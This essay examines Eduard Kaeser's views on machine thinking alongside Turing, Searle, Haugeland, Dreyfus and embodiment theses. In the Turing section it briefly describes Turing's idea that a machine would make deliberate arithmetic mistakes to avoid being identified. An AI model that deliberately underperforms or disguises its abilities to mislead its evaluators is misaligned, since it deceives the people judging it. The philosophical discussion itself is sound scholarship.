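# Eduard Kaeser on whether machines think and what distinguishes human intelligence

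## Who Eduard Kaeser is and what the essays ask

Eduard Kaeser, born in Bern in 1948, is a Swiss physicist, philosopher and essayist who writes in German for newspapers and magazines. He writes about the border between science and philosophy, and in later years mainly about how people see themselves once machines calculate, talk and solve problems alongside them. His essays address a general readership on a dispute that has run since the 1940s over whether a machine can think, and what humans could still call their own if it did.

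### From physics to the automaton

Eduard Kaeser outlines his career up to mid-2018 in *CV Eduard Kaeser*. He studied theoretical physics at the University of Bern, then history of science and philosophy, and took a doctorate in philosophy at the science faculty with the thesis "Fortschritt und Verdrängung" (progress and displacement). He then taught at the university temporarily. He also wrote a habilitation, the second thesis that universities in German-speaking countries traditionally expect of a future professor, but never submitted it because the supervising professor died. Until 2012 he taught physics and mathematics at a Gymnasium, a school that prepares pupils for university. While teaching, he wrote for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), *Die Zeit*, the *Wochenzeitung* and other papers.

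Kaeser's unsubmitted thesis was titled "Der Fremde, das Tier, der Automat" ("The Stranger, the Animal, the Automaton"). People have doubted whether each of these is a subject, which in philosophy means a being with its own point of view, as opposed to a thing that others merely observe and use. The machine was one case of a wider question in Kaeser's work about who or what counts as a subject. Part of the thesis went into his 2015 book *Artfremde Subjekte* (roughly, "subjects of an alien kind"). That same year he published an essay in a journal of animal ethics on what it is like to be an octopus, and in 2018 one in the NZZ on intelligent life in plants. His interest had settled on anthropology (the philosophical inquiry into what kind of being a human is) in the age of the artificial only "in recent times", as he put it in 2018. His NZZ column series from this phase is titled "Conditio techno-humana",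 a play on the Latin for the human condition.

The books follow a similar course. *Der Körper im Zeitalter seiner Entbehrlichkeit* (The Body in the Age of Its Dispensability) came out in Vienna in 2007, *Pop Science* in 2009 and *Kopf und Hand* (Head and Hand) in 2011. A book on multiculturalism followed in 2012 and one on the consolation of boredom in 2014. After *Artfremde Subjekte* came *Die Welträtsel sind nicht gelöst* (The Riddles of the World Are Not Solved) in 2017 and *Der Mensch im Technozän* (The Human Being in the Technocene), due in autumn 2018. The first book with artificial intelligence in its title is *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen*, an essay collection that the Basel publisher Schwabe scheduled for December 2025. Kaeser had addressed the subject much earlier in newspaper pieces, writing on the human being as a machine in 2011 and on Alan Turing, the mathematician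 who helped found computer science, in 2012.

In 2018 Kaeser won the cogito Prize, worth 50,000 Swiss francs, which a Swiss foundation awards every two years for bringing the humanities and the natural sciences closer together. The cogito foundation's press release, *«cogito-Preis 2018» geht an Dr. Eduard Kaeser, Philosoph und Physiker* (2018), cites his accounts of how physics and philosophy influence each other. The foundation's award speech, *Der «cogito-Preis 2018»* (2018), lists the questions in his essays, and only one of them, how people cope with digitisation, concerns computers. The others are ones a philosopher of physics would ask, such as whether the beauty of a theory may count for more than the chance to test it.

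Kaeser's own lecture at the ceremony better explains how his background in physics relates to his writing about machines. In *Naturwissenschaftliche Halbbildung* ("half an education in science"), Kaeser (2018) disagreed with the Oxford chemist Peter Atkins, who holds that only the natural sciences can answer the big questions and that questions about purpose or the self are unwarranted extrapolations from human experience. Kaeser replied that there is no such thing as *the* scientific method. Molecular geneticists, historians and string theorists work differently, and nobody has shown that one procedure guides them all. He had learned this almost fifty years earlier as a student at Bern, where physics students also read Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, two philosophers who had criticised the idea of a single method. He gave AI research as a more encouraging example, describing it as a patchwork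 of psychology, philosophy, neurology, mathematics, computer science and robotics in which no discipline treats another as a half-science. He said he often had the impression that robotics laboratories now raised more exciting philosophical problems than philosophy seminars did. But he added that anyone who writes about the ethics of AI should know both some computer science and how ethical arguments work.

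After his quarrel with Atkins, Kaeser criticised overreach by engineers in a 2025 essay, "Den Algorithmen ist die Demokratie scheissegal" (algorithms don't give a damn about democracy). The title adapts a line about computers and the world by the American philosopher John Haugeland. The essay appeared in *Menschliche Erkenntnis in der Ära Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a booklet from the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft that grew out of a lecture series at the University of Bern. Computer scientists now try to build fairness, accountability and transparency into their systems, and Kaeser welcomes this as an ethical awakening. But he argues that these are primarily political concepts, and that nobody can optimise them the way one optimises a machine.

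### The concepts behind the question

Much of the hope for thinking machines rests on the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, which a suitable machine could also carry out. Computation here means following a procedure in which each step depends only on the symbols at hand. To add 47 and 38, a pupil adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 and writes 8. The pupil can do this without knowing what a number is, and an adding machine made of toothed wheels also gets 85. Supporters of the theory hold that recognising a face and weighing up a job offer are also procedures of this sort, only far longer, and that devices other than the brain could run them. An early impulse for the theory came in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the behaviour of nerve networks in a logical calculus. If the theory is right, a machine that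 runs the right procedure literally thinks, just as the adding machine literally adds, rather than only imitating thought.

The pupil's sum also shows the difference between syntax, which is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics, which is what the symbols mean. Take the inference "All florps are grims; Otto is a florp; so Otto is a grim." It is plainly valid, and a very simple program can check it, even though "florp" and "grim" mean nothing, because the rule depends only on the position of the words. This is convenient for logicians, who can check proofs mechanically. But if a computer works on form alone, a theory of mind has to explain how meaning gets in, or why it need not.

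Intentionality is the property of thoughts and words of being about something. The term is misleading, because it has little to do with doing things on purpose. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge has a thought about milk, even if a flatmate drank the last of it an hour ago. A puddle on the kitchen floor isn't about anything. A shopping list can be about milk too, but only because somebody wrote it and somebody will read it that way, whereas the person's belief does not seem to depend on a reader. Philosophers still disagree about whether the sentences a machine produces are about things in the way the belief is, or only in the way the list is.

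The machines in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Suppose a user types "The capital of Switzerland is". A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic, governed by billions of adjustable values called parameters, turn these numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Bern" might get 93 per cent, "Zurich" 3 per cent, and thousands of other tokens the rest (these figures are invented). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one until the answer is complete.

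The parameters get their values in training. The training program compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, using a technique called backpropagation. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A network trained to predict ordinary text completes the sentence with "Bern" because people usually do, although Switzerland has no capital in law and Bern is officially the "federal city". Later training favours answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly, so a finished chatbot may well add this correction.

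In the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft booklet, Kaeser writes that neural networks consist of billions of parameters that turn a numerical input into a numerical output, and that their designers have at best a limited view of what goes on inside. This is accurate as far as it goes. He adds a law that he credits to the historian of technology George Dyson, which holds that any system complex enough to behave intelligently is too complex to understand completely. Neither the description nor the law settles whether networks understand anything. Turning numbers into numbers does sound like syntax without semantics, but a brain can be described just as drily, as cells that collect electrical signals and fire above a threshold, and nobody concludes that brains understand nothing. If networks are as opaque as Kaeser and Dyson say, one also cannot look inside and see that understanding is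 missing. The case against machine understanding therefore needs a further argument about what meaning requires.

### Three questions in one

One problem with the question "Can machines think?" is that people often mean different things by "thinking" when they answer it. For example, the Bern booklet's summary of a lecture by the philosopher Claus Beisbart defines thinking as executing algorithms, in contrast to acting, which is what robots do. By that definition a pocket calculator thinks, which leaves little to discuss. A few lines later, the summary distinguishes weak AI, which simulates human abilities "without real thinking", from strong AI, the attempt to build machines that can think and act independently. Weak AI also executes algorithms, so "thinking" must have a different meaning here.

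Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died. This raises three questions. The first is whether the machine has the ability to write a letter that consoles. A test will settle this, since we can give readers letters by people and letters by the machine and see which ones console them. The second is whether the machine understands the letter, with some grasp of what a father is and what it is to lose one, or has only put words in an order in which people tend to put them. The third is whether the machine is conscious, that is, whether it feels like anything to be that system while it produces the letter.

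A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The adding machine has an ability but no understanding. A newborn presumably feels pain but cannot write. Whether anything could understand without feeling is disputed. The questions also require different evidence. Tests can measure performance, but judging whether a machine understands requires some account of how words get their meaning, and judging whether it is conscious requires some account of which physical systems have experiences. No theory of the latter is generally accepted. The two most famous thought experiments in the field also address different questions. Turing's test of 1950, whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation, measures an ability. John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a man answers Chinese questions by following rules without knowing Chinese, is about understanding.

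Kaeser's essay in the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft booklet grants that machines are increasingly taking over human abilities, that they often do better than people, and that some of what they do looks superhuman. But he denies that chatbots write; he says they simulate writing. Anyone who asks why children should still learn to write when the machine does it just as well has, in his view, already fallen for the machine. However, simulating an activity can sometimes amount to doing it. A program that simulates addition does add, although a flight simulator does not fly. Whether simulated writing counts as writing depends on whether "writing" requires understanding, so Kaeser's claim about chatbots rests on a view about understanding.

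The essay states that view most directly. Kaeser says that a chatbot generates a sequence of words and does not "know" (the quotation marks are his) whether the sequence is true, let alone whether it means anything. The second claim is much stronger than the first, because a pupil who repeats a formula from a textbook may have no idea whether it is true and still know that it means something. Language models do invent facts, which supports the first claim, and the NZZ editor Ruth Fulterer also described this weakness in the Bern series. But people also confidently assert falsehoods while understanding what they are saying, so mistakes alone can't establish the second claim, that nothing in the machine amounts to grasping a meaning.

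The essay observes that people already speak loosely of automata that "decide" and "plan", and predicts that they may soon credit machines with consciousness, intentionality and even personhood. This could happen whether or not any machine ever feels anything. Schwabe's announcement of the 2025 collection also mentions the temptation to ascribe consciousness to machines. Marcus Moser, who introduced the Bern series, called AI a fourth insult to human vanity, after the three that Sigmund Freud had attributed to Copernicus, Darwin and himself. Moser also repeated the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that *Homo sapiens* rename itself *Homo sentiens*, the feeling human, because feeling and consciousness still set us apart from machines. Anyone who distinguishes humans this way has to show that machines do not feel. Kaeser's criticism of chatbots does not depend on this, because a machine could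 have feelings and still not know whether what it just said was true.

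## Whether computation or convincing behaviour amounts to thinking

### Turing's substitute for the question

One way to avoid disagreement over what "thinking" means is to stop using the word, as Turing (1950) did in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He rejected taking the meanings of "machine" and "think" from ordinary usage, because a Gallup poll would then decide the answer, and proposed a parlour game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by claiming to have shingled hair. The woman tries to help, but insisting that she is the woman is no use, since the man can type the same. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most later versions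 of the Turing test drop the man and the woman, and the judge has to tell a machine from a human.

Turing wanted to separate intellectual from physical capacities, and saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Philosophers who tie meaning to the body object to this separation, but typed questions can cover almost any subject. In his sample dialogue the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), sets a chess problem (the witness finds the mate) and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the witness replies 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

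A machine might think in its own way and still lose the imitation game. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play well. Losing therefore proves little about whether a machine thinks, although playing well counts in the machine's favour. Turing also asked only whether some imaginable digital computer would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

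Turing defined a digital computer as a machine that does what a human clerk could do with unlimited paper and a book of fixed rules. It has a store in place of the paper, a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. The instruction 6809430217, for example, could mean "add the number in position 6809 to the one in position 4302", with 17 as the code for this kind of addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, his paper took a fresh approach to the mind-body problem by relating it to computability, a mathematical concept he had introduced in 1936–7. He was also willing to admit machines whose builders had found a working method by experiment and could not properly describe it, so the opacity that Kaeser and Dyson emphasise in neural networks would not have disqualified them.

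Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-party version of the test with students and people recruited online. Each judge chatted with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then had to pick the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play an introverted young person fond of internet slang. Without that instruction, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's sentences into questions, 23 per cent of the time, and the language model GPT-4o 21 per cent of the time.

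GPT-4.5 comfortably passed by Turing's standard. But its parameters were the same with and without the slang, and a paragraph of acting directions can hardly have made much difference to whatever it understood about the world. GPT-4o, which could translate and write computer code, scored about the same as ELIZA, which could do neither. The judges were mostly measuring how human the machine's manner was. A longer test with expert judges would demand more, though the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that no amount of behaviour logically guarantees intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length, written in advance by programmers, and looks up each reply. It would pass, but all the intelligence would be the programmers'. Nobody could build such a table, because there are far too many possible conversations, and a language model has nowhere near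 enough parameters to contain one. The model must be producing its replies in some way that needs less storage, so its success is better evidence of intelligence than the table's would be.

In *Autonome Artefakte*, Kaeser (2004) observed that someone playing against a chess computer naturally sees an opponent and not a heap of circuits, just as one plays against a person and not against the person's neurons. To grant the device "subjectivity", he wrote, is primarily to describe a new way in which people deal with machines. It does not mean that anyone could install a "machine self" module, which he called an unfulfillable dream of roboticists. If he is right, a verdict of "human" in the Turing test reflects how the judge deals with the machine and leaves open whether it has an inner life. But his comparison also supports those who believe machines can think. Nobody concludes from a human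 opponent's neurons that the person isn't really playing, so the circuits alone are no reason to conclude that the computer isn't.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle wanted to show that a machine could pass Turing's test and still understand nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English that tells him which shapes to hand back when he is given others. The people outside call one batch a story and another questions about the story, but Searle doesn't know this. Suppose the story is about a man who orders a hamburger, gets it burnt and storms out without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. Searle looks up the shapes and answers "no" in perfect Chinese, without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger. Like Turing's clerk, he follows a book of rules, and he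 reports that doing so taught him nothing about what the symbols mean.

The thesis that Searle was attacking, as von Bülow (1990) puts it in *Chinesische Zimmer, Turnhallen und Gehirne*, is that a computer able to pass the Turing test can think in the same sense as a person. Searle called this "strong AI". Von Bülow distinguishes the thought experiment from a "formal proof" that Searle also offered. In its 1990 version the proof has three premises:

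1. Programs are formal: they specify operations on symbols by their shape alone.
2. Minds have contents: a thought is about something.
3. Syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it.

Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient by itself for having a mind. Few people dispute his first two premises. The third is close to the conclusion itself, so the argument depends heavily on whether the Chinese room story supports that premise.

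According to the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would now contain two systems. He might say yes when asked in English whether he likes hamburgers, but answer no in Chinese, without noticing the contradiction. If so, his sincere report that he doesn't understand Chinese comes from only one of the two systems.

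The size of the program also matters here. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce one token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a man doing one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. His impressions along the way are poor evidence about what the whole process amounts to. Patricia and Paul Churchland made a related objection in 1990. In their example, a sceptic hears that light consists of electromagnetic waves, moves a magnet about in a dark room, sees nothing and declares the theory refuted. The magnet does produce waves, but it would have to move back and forth hundreds of trillions of times a second for anyone to see them. Searle replied that light follows from the physical powers of electromagnetism, whereas symbols have no such powers just by being symbols. This is a fair distinction,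 but a running program is also a physical process, and Searle needed a reason why the brain's physical process produces meaning and the computer's cannot. He said that brains have the right causal powers but could not specify them.

According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with hamburgers. If the computer were in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols would be connected to things. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and that he would move the robot's arms without knowing it. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply admits that shuffling symbols is not enough, since the reply adds causal relations with the world. This contradicts strong AI in Searle's sense, though a supporter of embodiment can accept it.

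According to the other-minds reply, we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so consistency requires us to do the same for a machine that behaves as well. Turing argued along these lines in 1950, remarking that it is usual to have "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Searle objected that the issue is what we credit people with, and that it cannot just be the right outputs, because his Chinese room produces those too. This is correct, but it doesn't explain how to tell in practice whether something understands. With other people, we can also rely on their having brains like ours and having learned their words as we did. Neither is true of a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing how an understanding person sounds. The same sentence is therefore weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model.

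### Simulating a brain, computing and thinking

Kaeser's essay in the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft booklet is close to Searle in its verdict on chatbots, which Kaeser says produce words without knowing whether they mean anything. However, the philosopher of AI he honours there is Haugeland, and he does not argue from the formality of programs. He also writes that the systems are still in their infancy and will grow up. Searle's argument does not allow for this, because a program with more rules would still only be following rules.

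How far such criticism applies depends on which of three claims it addresses: that a computer can simulate a brain, that the brain itself computes, or that computing is sufficient for thought. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle accepted that computers can simulate brains, as they can simulate the weather, but denied that running a program is sufficient for thought. He argued that the question of whether the brain computes has no clear sense, because nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one. He said that, with enough freedom in assigning symbols, one could find a word-processing program running in the wall behind him. His critics reply that a real computer, unlike the wall, would also have responded correctly if the user had pressed a different key.

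One can accept any of these claims without the others. Perhaps the brain computes, but thought also requires a body or a particular chemistry. A computer might also think even if the brain does not compute, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. In March 2016, Kaeser published an essay in the NZZ titled "Das Gehirn rechnet nicht" (the brain does not compute). On its own, the title contradicts only the claim that the brain computes. Even if true, it would not rule out simulating a brain or show that machines cannot think.

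Kaeser's remarks about chatbots refute only a crude version of the claim that computing is sufficient for thought. If chatbots compute but understand nothing, then not all computing is thinking, which a pocket calculator already shows. Supporters of the computational theory of mind hold that the *right* computation would be sufficient, and the failings of today's chatbots cannot rule that out. To rule it out, Kaeser would need something as general as Searle's third premise or an account of what else meaning requires.

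The Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft booklet's summary of Beisbart's lecture has the opposite problem, because it defines thinking so that computing is sufficient. By that definition, Searle's man is thinking when he follows the rule book. Searle could accept this use of the word and still ask his question about understanding. The summary requires strong AI to act independently, but this does not answer his question either. An AI agent might work on a task for days without supervision, and one could still ask whether its words mean anything to it.

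### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is in some ways a better test than conversation, because a system can't prove a theorem by using slang or acting shy. AI systems now solve major open problems. If a system also writes its proof for the program Lean, Lean can verify each step.

Lean checks only the form of an argument, like the program that can check an inference about florps and grims. A system that uses Lean can find out whether its argument is valid, so Kaeser's complaint that a chatbot does not know whether its words are true needs qualifying here. His complaint that it does not know whether they mean anything is harder to test. Searle could say that a man following a long enough rule book would also have found the proof without learning what a number is.

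But a mathematics teacher decides whether a student has understood a proof by asking why the theorem fails without one of its assumptions, or whether the same idea works on a similar problem. These questions test abilities, and we can test a machine for them too. A machine that did well would have understood the proof in the sense that matters in a mathematics seminar. Anyone who still denied that it understood would have to mean by "understanding" something that makes no difference to how well the machine does mathematics, and would then need some other reason to believe that the student has it. Searle had a reason unrelated to mathematics, which was that the student has a human brain.

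A mathematician could object that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. This objection concerns the purpose of mathematics and doesn't support Searle, because it would still apply if a machine understood its own proof perfectly but no mathematician could follow it.

Kaeser is closer to this objection than to Searle. He wrote in 2004 that the deep challenge of autonomous machines is that humans now have to prove their own excellence against them. In the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft booklet, he warns against concluding that people should give up an ability once they have automated it, and quotes Kant's mockery of those who need not think as long as they can pay. His warning would apply even if machines really did think.

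## Whether meaning needs a living body and something at stake

### Haugeland's argument from care

Kaeser says that a chatbot doesn't know whether its words mean anything. To defend this he needs an account of what meaning requires, and John Haugeland had one. In the booklet of the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft, Kaeser calls Haugeland one of the deepest thinkers about artificial intelligence and describes the title of his own essay as a sort of bow to him. The title adapts Haugeland's remark, in his 1979 paper "Understanding Natural Language", that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. Kaeser turns the line into a remark about democracy, but Haugeland was writing about what a computer would need in order to understand an ordinary story.

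It would need common sense, among other things. One of Haugeland's examples is the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet." Grammar allows "it" to mean the bathtub, but readers know that people put wet coats where they can drip. In 1979 a programmer would have had to supply such facts by hand. Language models now handle such sentences easily because they have learned what they need from text.

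Haugeland thought that stories also pose a problem that no supply of facts would solve. They are full of people who feel guilty, make fools of themselves or try to keep their self-respect. He argued that readers can follow this only because they also have lives that can go well or badly, and care what sort of person to be. A computer has no such life, so he concluded that it can't really read. It is doubtful, though, that understanding why something matters requires having something matter to oneself. A historian who doesn't care about honour can still explain why a duellist risked death over an insult. Haugeland could reply that the historian relies on caring about other things. That is probably true of historians, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to understand the duellist. Haugeland's argument is also more convincing for novels than for instructions on changing a tyre.

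Haugeland's later essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) extends the argument to thoughts about any object. Suppose a cashier counts the coins in a till and gets 31, then counts again and gets 32. The cashier will not accept both results, so he counts a third time. For Haugeland, this refusal is part of what makes the numbers claims about the coins. Someone equally happy with 31 and 32 would only be reciting numerals. Kaeser comes close to this idea when he calls the will to truth the basic motive of democracy and cites the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who held that anyone who wants to have ideas must first want the truth. Kaeser is talking about citizens, but applying the idea to chatbots would give him a better argument than pointing to their mistakes, since a system could be right every time and still not care about being wrong.

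However, an AI agent that writes a program and rewrites it when it fails a test behaves much like the cashier. Brian Cantwell Smith, who developed Haugeland's ideas in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes "reckoning", which computers do superbly, from "judgment", which requires holding oneself answerable to the world. On this view the agent only reckons, because it corrects its errors without caring about them. The fact that training rewarded correction isn't enough to show this, since evolution and strict teachers made people careful too, and nobody infers that people only seem to care. Smith and Haugeland need some other difference between caring about the truth and reliably acting as if one did.

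### Dreyfus's argument from know-how

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught Haugeland at Berkeley, began his argument with human skill. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. Dreyfus objected that knowing a rule isn't enough to know when it applies. For example, a driver should keep a safe distance from the car in front, but what is safe depends on the rain, the brakes and whether the driver ahead seems lost. One can add a rule for each of these, but each will have its own exceptions, and any rule for recognising the exceptions will need interpreting too. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they already know their way around. Their bodies have habits and needs, which make some things in a situation stand out while the rest hardly register.

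Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that learners begin with rules and stop relying on them as they become experts. They had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read out to him at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own. This is good evidence that he wasn't consciously working through variations, but much weaker evidence that his brain wasn't computing, since a brain can compute without the person being aware of it.

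Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. Neural networks are a harder case for him, because they learn conversation from examples rather than from rules they are given, somewhat as experts do in his account. He and his brother anticipated this case in a 1988 paper, where they argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Language models count heavily against that prediction. In a sense their know-how comes from the embodied people who wrote the text, but a great deal can be acquired this way, including the knowledge of what to do with a wet raincoat.

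### What Kaeser says about the body

Kaeser's argument about skill resembles that of Dreyfus, but his 2004 essay on autonomous artefacts does not cite Dreyfus or Haugeland. Its sources include the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, on whom Dreyfus also relied, and Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who wrote about tacit knowledge. Kaeser discusses *Einleibung*, the way people absorb a tool into the body as they get used to it. We say "I'm driving in the nail" without mentioning the hammer, he points out, because it works like a part of us while we use it. His example from Merleau-Ponty is a woman with a feather in her hat who keeps it clear of anything that might crush it, without calculating the distance, because she feels where the feather is as she feels where her hand is. Kaeser writes that such a habit is a competence of the body, or in Merleau-Ponty's phrase a knowledge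 that is in the hands, rather than explicit knowledge or mere automatism.

Kaeser makes a similar point about seeing. A microscope gives a sharp but very thin view, and whatever lies outside the plane of focus disappears. Ordinary sight has depth because the eyes are in a body and the body is in an environment, so a person sees with the whole body. Kaeser calls this a triviality that people have rediscovered through instruments. Similarly, he says, pilots have begun to prize manual flying again as their aircraft increasingly fly themselves. He quotes the French sociologist Victor Scardigli, who wrote that a classic aeroplane demanded the pilot's whole body and the attention of all the senses.

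The essay is mainly about people and what becomes of their abilities once machines take them over. Kaeser wants to keep the body central to technology, where others see only what technology has left over. However much I treat my body as a device, he says, it is still the centre of my life, and I cannot step outside my existence as a bodily person. He worried that people would come to understand a good life "in a world of devices" merely as good functioning. He reused the quoted phrase in the subtitle of his essay collection on the body, *Der Körper im Zeitalter seiner Entbehrlichkeit* (Passagen Verlag, 2008).

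In a footnote to the 2004 essay, Kaeser writes that there is no "hammer in itself", because a hammer belongs with the hand of someone who has ideas and purposes. He calls a device artificially embodied intentionality. If chatbots are devices in this sense, their sentences are about things only in the way a shopping list is, because of the people who write and read it. This description is plausible for a hammer, whose maker knows what it is for, but less obviously true of a network that produces a proof its designers had never thought of, even though they intended it to produce proofs.

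### Three theses about embodiment

Writers on embodiment often treat three claims as one: that a system needs a body to acquire intelligence, that bodily activity is part of thinking, and that only a living being has anything at stake. Each claim needs different evidence, and a machine could meet some of these conditions but not others.

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on acquiring abilities through a body. They raised kittens in the dark, apart from daily sessions in pairs on a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a gondola, so both saw much the same stripes go by. The walkers later avoided a visible drop, but the passengers did so only after a couple of days of running about freely. So kittens seem to need to move themselves to learn to use their eyes. But the passengers were just as alive as the walkers. They had lacked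 control over their own movement, which a robot can have.

Language gives people another way to learn. In a 1978 study, Gloria Marmor asked people blind from early childhood to judge how similar various colours are, and their answers produced something close to sighted people's colour wheel. They knew that orange lies between red and yellow without having seen any of them. Presumably they didn't know what orange looks like, but they had learned a good part of the word's meaning from other people's talk. They also had bodies and plenty of other experience, so the study doesn't show that language is enough by itself.

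Kaeser's essay most clearly supports the thesis that bodily activity is part of thinking, since it describes hands that know and seeing with the whole body. Haugeland defended a version of this thesis in "Mind Embodied and Embedded" (1995), arguing that a driver's ability to get to San Jose lies partly in the road, since the driver only has to pick the right one and stay on it. Both are persuasive about practical skills, but they give little reason to think that someone lying still in the dark has to move to work out whether 91 is prime. Kaeser also writes that humans are what they are through active bodily engagement with the world, which favours the thesis about acquiring intelligence, but only for humans.

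The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic argument that only living things can care about anything in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone can exist without doing anything, but an organism dies if it stops taking in matter and replacing its own parts. So from the beginning, an organism has something at stake in what it does. Kaeser comes nearest to this view when he takes up Haugeland's line that computers don't care, and when he dismisses a built-in "machine self" as a dream of roboticists. But Haugeland's claim is weaker than the claim that only living things can care, and his argument doesn't mention metabolism. In 2004 Kaeser even wanted people to perceive something more than "mere" functioning in what devices do.

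### Who can be thirsty

An example, which is neither Kaeser's nor Haugeland's, helps clarify what each thesis requires. Suppose a hiker, a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner all use the word "thirst".

A hiker has been walking uphill for two hours. Sweating has made her blood saltier, cells in her brain have responded, and she says "I'm thirsty" and starts to think about the spring around the next bend. Without water she would die within days. A chatbot can explain the salt and the brain cells better than she can, and sensibly advises her to drink. It learned the word from people who had been thirsty. As far as anyone can tell, nothing gets better or worse for the chatbot if she ignores the advice. A cleaning robot displays "thirst" when its battery falls to 15 per cent, then stops work and returns to its charging dock. Unlike the chatbot's explanation, this message reports a condition of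 the machine that produces it, and it can be false if the sensor is faulty.

The robot has a body and uses it, so the thesis that bodily activity is part of thinking gives no reason to rank it below the hiker. By Jonas's standard, it still has nothing at stake. If its battery runs flat, the carpet stays dirty, which matters to the owner but not to the robot. Someone can recharge it months later and it will work as before. But being able to restart is not decisive evidence that nothing is at stake. Tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops and revive years later when they get wet, yet few people would conclude that water doesn't matter to them.

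The meaning of "thirst" doesn't lie in the hiker's dry mouth either. Some people with damage to the hypothalamus never feel thirst and drink fixed amounts on doctor's orders, yet they understand the word well enough to explain their condition. Haugeland can accept this, since plenty of other things matter to these patients. But if they can understand thirst through hunger or tiredness, understanding the word doesn't require the feeling it names, and he has to explain why it requires any feeling or concern at all.

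Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of, would respond by improving the robot. They might make a flat battery erase everything it has learned about the house. The robot could then learn to plan its day around sockets, leave a room half-cleaned when its charge is low and look for a new socket when somebody blocks the old one. Eventually, low charge would play the same role in the robot as thirst does in the hiker, and functionalists would say that charging now matters to it. This doesn't support the same conclusion about the chatbot, because the possibility of such an arrangement doesn't mean the chatbot has one.

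A defender of Jonas can answer that the manufacturer chose the robot's goal, whereas the hiker's need for water comes with being alive. But the hiker didn't choose her need either; it evolved in her ancestors through natural selection. If the objection is instead that the robot wouldn't *feel* anything, then the argument from care has become an argument about consciousness. I think that is the real disagreement, and there is no accepted theory of which systems are conscious.

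Some roboticists agree that intelligence needs a body but deny that the body has to be alive. Around 1990 Rodney Brooks at MIT built insect-like robots that walked and avoided obstacles using continual sensor readings instead of a central model of their surroundings. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio went further and proposed robots made of soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout, that would have to keep their own condition within safe limits. They thought such a machine might come to have something like feelings. They agreed with Haugeland that something has to be at stake, and treated this as a design requirement.

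### What errors in perception can show

Models that take both images and text sometimes make mistakes about simple images, such as miscounting objects, even when they answer difficult written questions well. This might seem to favour the critics, since it is roughly what one would expect if Kaeser is right that people see with the whole body, and if models that learn from stored pictures miss something that children learn by moving around.

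But a model may also misread a picture because, for example, software lost fine detail when converting the image into numbers, or because the model has seen too few pictures of that kind. Better software or more training might fix these problems without giving the model a body.

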